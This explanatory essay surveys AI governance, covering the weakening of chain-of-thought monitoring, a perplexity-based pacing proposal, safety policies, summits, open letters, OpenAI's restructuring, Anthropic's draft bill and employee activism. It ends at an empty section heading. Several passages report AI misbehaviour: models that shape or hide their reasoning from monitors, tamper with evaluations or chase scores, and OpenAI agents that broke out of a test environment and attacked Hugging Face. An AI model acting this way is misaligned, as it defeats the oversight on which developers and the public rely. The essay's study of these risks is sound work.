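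Chains of thought seem to be becoming less useful for monitoring models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that people should expect the main ways of auditing alignment to degrade further as models improve, and looked ahead to a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. According to IT之家, Kaplan agreed that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. He also disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the contents of its chain of thought on request. Such a model could presumably also do this without being asked.

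Kaplan still thought monitoring could catch specific misbehaviour, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or tampering with an evaluation, as long as developers strengthened the monitoring models as the monitored ones grew. That would be useful, but it is a more modest hope than the 2025 paper's, and it requires a trustworthy monitor.

### A speed limit based on prediction

Pachocki made these remarks in a proposal to slow development. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he suggested that labs agree not to pass certain limits, set partly by perplexity, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

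Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text it hasn't seen, based on the tokens before it. Researchers average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity, or loss. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

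OpenAI has made roughly that much progress since 2022. On a dataset made from the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He worried that AI would start making discoveries in pretraining research as suddenly as it had in mathematics, perhaps in 2027, and too quickly for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

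Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures for METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models. They found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though it said AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

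Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses. Labs test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, nobody knows how low it can go, and it doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) concentrated on the last of these in his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised OpenAI for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but thought a limit based on loss had drawbacks that other measures would need to make up for.

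OpenAI's older models illustrate the problem. IT之家 took the index scores below from Kaplan's article. They come from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

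Reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores. He preferred a mix of measures, including tests of finished models and of how well they evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

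Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple limit under which labs would train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought this would be good, though not as good as other proposals, and that labs could game it. They pointed out that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would have a terrible perplexity score because it would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z.

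Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects improvements in method. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought this made it a much better choice for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan's article offers some support, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, a threshold some regulators have used to decide which models deserve scrutiny.

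As of early December, no lab had agreed to a limit, but the proposal did lead one rival to publish commercially sensitive curves within two weeks. Kaplan said he was responding in kind. An outside campaigner could have asked for those curves but would have had none to offer in exchange.

### Rules from outside the companies

METR got companies to change their practices from outside. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it couldn't yet do so reliably. Tests like this raised the question of what a company should do once a model can do these things.

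The team proposed that developers write frontier safety policies in advance, promising to stop if the required safeguards aren't ready. This avoids an argument about whether AI is dangerous now, because people who expect the danger to be decades away give up little by signing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had such policies by May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own.

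Amodei has described one way practices like this spread. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but noted that candidates have a reason to exaggerate, since praising the practice may help them get the job. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence, and he is more likely to remember the successes.

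In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its most demanding commitment, a promise to stop development if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kaplan told *TIME* that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while rivals were racing ahead. METR's original proposal was vulnerable to this, because a conditional promise is easy to make while the condition is far away and harder to keep as it gets closer.

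The changes that remain are considerable. Frontier developers employ people to test for dangerous capabilities, and they publish the results. Without METR's proposal, some of this would probably not exist or would have come later. Companies would have done some testing anyway to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, but they would have been less likely to state in advance what result would count as dangerous. Critics in 2026 would then have had no written promise to cite against Anthropic.

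METR is also less of an outsider than this suggests. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it hired from organisations close to the movement's main funders, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer, which has the same main funder as much of the field, found that people generally seemed to handle these ties in good faith, but that the ties at least look like conflicts of interest. They probably also helped METR get access to unreleased models, since companies are more willing to show these to former colleagues than to strangers.

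### Evaluators inside the building

Outside testers used to get a model for a short time before its release, often without seeing how the company had trained it or was using it internally. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with working access inside a frontier lab, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI gave METR six days of access. That is long enough to read many transcripts and question staff about them, which outsiders almost never get to do, but too short to observe how a company makes decisions over the life of a model. With so little time, an evaluator also depends heavily on the company to point out what is worth examining.

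METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic went further, estimating that by October the pace of AI research and development there had doubled, probably because of automation, though the true figure could have been anything from a 30% increase to a tripling. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic did not let METR examine how the company divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, or publish the company's own view of how much progress it was making on fundamental algorithms. Safety experts criticised Anthropic for this, reasonably, since those are two of the numbers an outsider would most want. But METR was free to reveal that the restrictions existed, and its main finding alarmed many people in the field.

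Mowshowitz noted that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow embedded evaluators in at least some form. The announcement alone does not establish how long evaluators may stay, what they may see, or whether they can publish without the company's approval.

Anthropic's latest promises show why these details matter. At the end of November it said that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and that it had delayed its next pretraining run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objected that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the run's original and new dates. The waiting period also exempts safety work, and the company decides which work counts as safety. An embedded evaluator could check the dates against internal records and see what staff were using the model for. But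 to judge whether the exemption was so broad that the waiting period had little effect, the evaluator would need to know how much computing power went to each kind of research, which Anthropic wouldn't let METR examine.

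## What have conferences, open letters and campaigns achieved?

Frontier safety policies spread beyond the first few labs partly because 16 companies promised at a government summit to write them, so the summit deserves some credit. It is harder to say how much, because some of the people who act in line with a summit agreement or open letter would have done so anyway. Some signatories have also done the opposite of what they signed.

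### The summer that gave AI its name

In August 1955 John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues from industry asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten scientists together the following summer to work on what McCarthy called "artificial intelligence". They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The foundation gave them $7,500.

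The 1956 meeting produced no joint report. People came and went and mostly stuck to their own research, and McCarthy later admitted there was less collaboration than he had wanted. The most impressive program there proved theorems in logic, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had designed it before the meeting.

Several participants went on to run the laboratories that dominated American AI for decades. They would probably have been leading figures without the Dartmouth meeting, because McCarthy had invited people already working on the subject. The meeting's clearest contribution was the name "artificial intelligence". Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing", which would have made it harder to raise money but might also have spared the field some of the expectations that Lighthill found it had failed to meet.

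### How DeepMind met its investor

The most consequential result of MIRI's annual Singularity Summit, an outreach event, may have been DeepMind. Two speakers at the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were about to start the company in London with Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build AGI, which hardly any investor took seriously at the time. Cade Metz tells the story in *Genius Makers* (2021). Hassabis and Legg went partly because Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for the Summit and would be there. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of pitching. Thiel invited the two men back to explain their plan, and his firm later invested about £1.4 million.

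The link between a conference and an outcome is unusually clear here because the people involved describe it themselves. But the founders already had their plan, and they chose the Summit to reach one rich investor. The organisers provided a place where someone could pitch AGI to an investor without sounding mad. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, although some of its other early backers, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, moved in the same circles.

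### Puerto Rico and OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where researchers from companies and universities met people who worried about AI. Many attendees later signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed it. The letter came with a list of research problems and did not call for anyone to stop their work.

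Elon Musk, who had attended the meeting, pledged $10 million within days. The institute received almost 300 applications and in July announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The link between the meeting and the grants is strong, because the same organisation ran the meeting, wrote up the priorities and awarded the money. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and might have donated without the meeting, but there was hardly any other programme he could have funded.

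The case for crediting the Puerto Rico conference with OpenAI's founding is much weaker. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with a nonprofit owning the technology. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's later restructuring, quoted this message and argued that the founders had wanted to avoid becoming either another profit-driven rival to Google or an academic safety lab with no direct influence over the most advanced systems. Altman's message was about Google, not a conference. Puerto Rico may have made Musk more receptive to it, but he already had strong views on the subject and had invested in DeepMind.

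If the conference helped start OpenAI, that was its largest effect. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, nearly nineteen times what the 37 research teams received.

### Did the warnings start the race?

Together these stories make a case against trying to influence AI from outside the field. An organisation that wanted to warn people about AI helped DeepMind find its first large investor, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google wouldn't build AGI first, and people who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic. In a February 2023 post, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wants companies like OpenAI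 to stop, but he knows first-hand why OpenAI was started.

One objection is that somebody would have built powerful AI anyway. Google had its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, by 2011, and Hinton's 2012 ImageNet result would have attracted money even if Thiel had never met Hassabis. In 2017, Google researchers outside DeepMind published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

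That answers only part of the objection. Many companies wanted better image recognition and translation, but according to Not For Private Gain, DeepMind was the only major company openly trying to build AGI in 2015. OpenAI's founders were reacting to that ambition. Without DeepMind, large companies might have spent a few more years building useful products before anyone raced for AGI. Nobody can test this, and ChatGPT's commercial success would presumably have started a race whenever it came.

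Another defence is that founders who had heard the warnings ran their companies differently. DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but the board met in 2015 and achieved very little. A more lasting difference was that DeepMind and OpenAI both hired safety researchers early, and those researchers' joint work led to RLHF. A founder who had never heard of the problem might have hired none for years. Anyone who makes this defence still has to show that the early safety work was worth the lost time, which is roughly what Christiano and Habryka disagreed about.

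### Twenty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. Attendees voted on a draft list of principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% supported. One was that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, signed the principles.

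California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding 2018 resolution. OpenAI's Charter, published the same year, promises to help a careful rival, which looks like the cooperation principle applied to one company. Sutskever could have brought the idea to the Charter, or OpenAI's staff could have reached it on their own, and there is no record that settles which. After ChatGPT, the signatories' companies competed intensely. The 90% rule probably made the principles easier to ignore, because it excluded anything specific enough for a company to dislike.

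### Four government summits

Governments began holding their own meetings in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and governments commissioned an international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

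The institutes are probably the most useful thing these summits produced. But Britain had already set aside £100 million that spring for the taskforce that became its institute, so the summit gave ministers a deadline and an audience more than the idea. Companies were slow to cooperate, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most had still not let the British institute test models before release. Cooperation improved later that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with the American institute. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

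At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that outsiders could check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, ten of them from the original 16. One of those ten, xAI, had published only a draft, and it then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

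Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies before the Seoul summit, so the summit didn't prompt theirs. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs within the same fortnight in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, so the summit probably influenced them.

A company can also publish a weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores cover the written policies, not whether companies followed them.

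In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of its safety testing. Google disagreed. The parliamentarians could have criticised the release without the summit, but the summit gave them a commitment by Google to cite.

The promises also influenced the law, though mostly in a mild form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared bills in several American states up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, which Not For Private Gain (2026) called a watered-down version of the company's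 older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical capability and to work with outside testers. In the newer one, OpenAI doesn't commit to stopping and wrote only that it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI can be penalized for breaking the newer one, which is presumably why it promised less.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. This was a clear step backwards for anyone who had hoped that Bletchley would lead to binding limits. The hosts had changed the meetings' purpose, as the titles suggest. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

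India hosted the February 2026 summit and concentrated on spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. Dario Amodei spoke there on 19 February (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). That same month Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is hard to reconcile with the promise it had signed in Seoul. The summits had not made anyone responsible for enforcing that promise.

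### Three letters

| Letter | Signatories | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No lab announced a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Several hundred | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | Leaders quoted it, without agreeing on measures |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 100,000 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | A bill in Congress, but no ban |

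The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, whose signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop voluntarily. Musk signed it, although he had incorporated xAI a few weeks earlier. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He also criticised the letter, and OpenAI was probably busy turning GPT-4 into products, so this may not have been the partial compliance it looks like. OpenAI did pause training in September 2026, three and a half years after the letter, but by then a string of security incidents could explain the decision.

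The letter did better at getting politicians to talk. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act cited it in their own letter, which called for a global summit. Britain announced one in June. But the parliamentarians had asked the American president and the head of the European Commission, not Britain, so this shows at most that the letter helped spread the idea of a summit.

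The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach with its one-sentence extinction statement, which asked for almost nothing. That is surely why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of three frontier labs, could sign it alongside Hinton and Bengio. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her main speech of the year. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit about a week after the statement came out, but he had met the three lab leaders the week before it, so he was clearly already interested.

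Signatures can be useful long after news coverage ends. When campaigners asked two attorneys general to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, they cited Altman's signature as evidence of how dangerous OpenAI believed AGI could be.

The superintelligence statement had the most signatories and the boldest demand. Its supporters ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have since proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Casar was still promoting the bill on 30 November 2026. Their ban goes further than the statement, whose signatories would lift the prohibition once its two conditions were met. Casar and Sanders may have taken the idea from the statement, but by then they could also point to AI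 agents breaking into other companies' systems and to warnings from employees of AI companies.

### OpenAI and the attorneys general

Unlike the previous three letters, which addressed the world in general, Not For Private Gain was addressed to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that a for-profit company would run its operations, while the nonprofit would take shares in that company and do charitable work. In April 2025 a group of lawyers, AI researchers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to keep the nonprofit in control.

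OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025, after agreeing to 20 concessions. The comparison below comes from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Issue | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Terms reached, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | Yes, for safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's control | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Approves safety and security decisions, appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
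| Oversight by the attorneys general | Almost none | Yes, including regular meetings |
| Majority of independent directors | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a careful rival | No by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 9–19%, from press reports | 26%, plus rights to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

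The campaigners called the final terms a substantial improvement on the December plan but still thought they were contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Before 2025 the nonprofit controlled the whole company. It also had the right to govern AGI and the right to receive all profits above a cap, and it lost both rights. So the final terms look better than the December plan but worse than the arrangement they replaced.

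OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025, less than two weeks after the letter appeared, that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. This is stronger evidence of influence than most campaigners get. But Jennings had told a court in December 2024 that she was already reviewing the plan, so the letter didn't start the investigation. Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring, and a coalition of Californian charities was lobbying Bonta separately. The letter probably helped by giving the two offices a detailed legal argument and a list of safeguards to ask for, with the authority of people who had worked at the company. The final terms cover many of those safeguards.

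The attorneys general could also delay OpenAI's restructuring, because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it went ahead. A delay past the end of the year would have let one large investor reduce its commitment. The people who signed the pause letter had nothing comparable to withhold.

The attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions they had won. The Charter's promise to help a careful rival therefore survived when Altman left it out of his 2026 principles. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where the campaigners thought it would need to be to bind the company legally.

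The safety terms have had a mixed first year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety and security committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. He didn't give dates, and the committee existed before the restructuring, so the new terms may have protected its power to request delays without having led to either one. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had dedicated staff.

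The committee's right to halt a model faced its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to that evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, that right had very little practical effect that month.

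### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and let outside evaluators review them. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

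Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the possible harm from allowing it. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

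The critics worried most about preemption, because the draft federal law would have overridden much of California's and New York's new AI legislation. Hashim thought it would also stop states from suspending a dangerous model. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, noticed that the clause on suspension wasn't connected to the bill's preemption section, so states would technically have kept that power, though he doubted that anyone had intended this. He suggested letting state attorneys general take cases to the same federal court. He also had some sympathy for Anthropic, since parts of the Trump administration were hostile to the company and might have abused broader powers.

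Anthropic responded within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put ideas the company had published in June into legislative language, and that some newer ideas weren't ready for a bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Cimino conceded the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the reply dealt with details and missed the central problem. Likewise, as Wiblin understood it, the promised rewrite would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but not halt a model.

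That concession was small, but the critics almost certainly caused it. Cimino made it in direct reply to them, it concerned the passage they had attacked, and Anthropic had no other obvious reason to announce it that weekend.

A bigger change came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, including government power to block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the government could block training as well as release, even without an imminent risk, and Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. On both points he was much closer to the critics than to the October draft.

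It is less clear that the critics deserve credit for this, because several other things had changed. Amodei had raised the idea of blocking models that passed capability thresholds in September, before the leak. In June he had called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft, and Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). So the draft was arguably an exception to what the company had been saying, and the essay partly returned to it.

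The politics had also changed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November, 11 days before the essay, Representative Lori Trahan announced that her FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main bill in Congress already included a federal floor when Amodei endorsed one, and a company still asking for more would have been negotiating against the Democrats who were about to run the committees.

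## What power do researchers have over the companies that employ them?

The critics of Anthropic's draft bill could embarrass the company but couldn't stop anyone there from working, whereas its researchers could stop work themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. He argued that because researchers were scarce, "researchers individually have a lot of power". Belfield opened his 2020 study of activism with this remark, then asked when it holds.

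### What makes a walkout costly

Bargaining power is the ability to impose losses on the other side if you fail to agree, while avoiding or absorbing your own. A lab that loses a researcher in the middle of a training run may lose weeks of work on a very expensive model, while she may have an equally well-paid job by the following month. She needs both advantages, because if she couldn't afford to leave, her managers could ignore a threat to quit even if they couldn't replace her.

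Belfield considered five economic conditions from research on unions and thought four favoured AI staff. Technology products need constant maintenance, so managers can't simply wait out a dispute. Labs depend on highly skilled people and can't carry on with a skeleton crew, and demand for those people exceeded supply. Staff also seemed willing to act together or leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few AI staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements, which limited what they could say even after leaving.

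He was unsure how long the shortage would last, because universities were training many more people. The shortage has become more extreme at the top of the profession. In 2018, specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. By 2025, companies were offering the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

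But companies pay that much for people who can make models more capable. Safety researchers probably have less leverage, because labs can replace them more easily. So the employees best placed to slow a lab down are often the ones who work on capabilities.

Staff at the large AI companies have acted together several times, with very different results.

| Action | Signatories | Demand | What followed |
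|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | Give up a military contract | Google didn't renew it |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board |
| Google, April 2026 | More than 600 | Refuse classified military work | Google signed a contract the same day |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 at several companies | US support for tools to slow AI if necessary | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter |

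### Google and the Pentagon

In March 2018 it became public that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, a number that later grew to roughly 4,000, and several people resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons. That October it also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

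The staff almost certainly caused the June decision, since Google had been defending the contract until they objected. The decision was fairly cheap for Google, though. Press reports put the initial contract at about $9 million, but some people at Google expected it to grow a lot. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed what Google did much more than what the military could do.

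Employees also had to mount a new protest for each project. In August 2018 they learned that Google was secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and circulated another letter. According to Belfield, two of them complained that relying on staff protests amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

In February 2025, Google removed its weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Hassabis, who had once told researchers how much power they had, co-wrote the post explaining the change. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), he cited global competition for leadership in AI. By December, the Pentagon was offering all its personnel a chatbot based on Google's Gemini.

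On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that harmful uses could occur on classified networks without their knowing or being able to stop them, as Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reported. The same day, Google signed a classified contract that lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose".

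Google called the deal an extension of an existing contract and said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The contract has similar wording but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticised Anthropic's bill, said the wording had no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

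The second protest probably failed for several reasons. Google's parent company grew from roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 to about 190,000 by late 2025, and the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.3%. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to classified work, so a refusal by Google would have denied the Pentagon very little. Refusing had also become risky, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it demanded contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

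Money alone doesn't explain why Google signed the contract. Reuters valued deals of this kind at up to $200 million each, about what a company might pay to hire one elite researcher. If even a few such researchers had credibly threatened to leave, signing would have looked like a bad deal. Google's managers presumably didn't expect them to leave, or thought good relations with the government were worth more than the contract itself.

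Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to persuade the company privately. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch and drafted a framework for the deal, but nobody evaluated his draft. He says senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't give in. In October, when the contract was almost six months old, the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had resigned over military work or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

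In 2020, Belfield compared AI staff to a player with a veto, because the government and a company's managers needed their agreement to go ahead with military work. That reasonably described Google in 2018, but in 2026 its managers went ahead without staff agreement.

### The petition that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff had far more success in November 2023. On the 17th the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days most employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and the number of signatories soon passed 700 out of about 770. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

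OpenAI's staff had unusually strong bargaining power. Without them, the company would have had almost nothing left, and they could leave easily because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Business Insider reported the following month that many had not wanted to work at Microsoft, but this hardly weakened their threat, because the board couldn't safely assume they were bluffing. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the staff didn't win entirely by themselves.

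The employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some may have signed because they admired Altman, and others mainly because they wanted to sell their shares.

This case gives some reason to doubt that staff power makes labs more careful. OpenAI had given its nonprofit board control so that the board could put the mission ahead of profit, and the employees overruled it. The directors had complained about Altman's candour, not about a dangerous model, so the petition was not simply a vote against safety. But it showed later directors that they might lose their seats if they used their powers against the staff's wishes. Employees who wanted a faster release could use the same threat to oppose a pause.

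### A letter that the managers signed too

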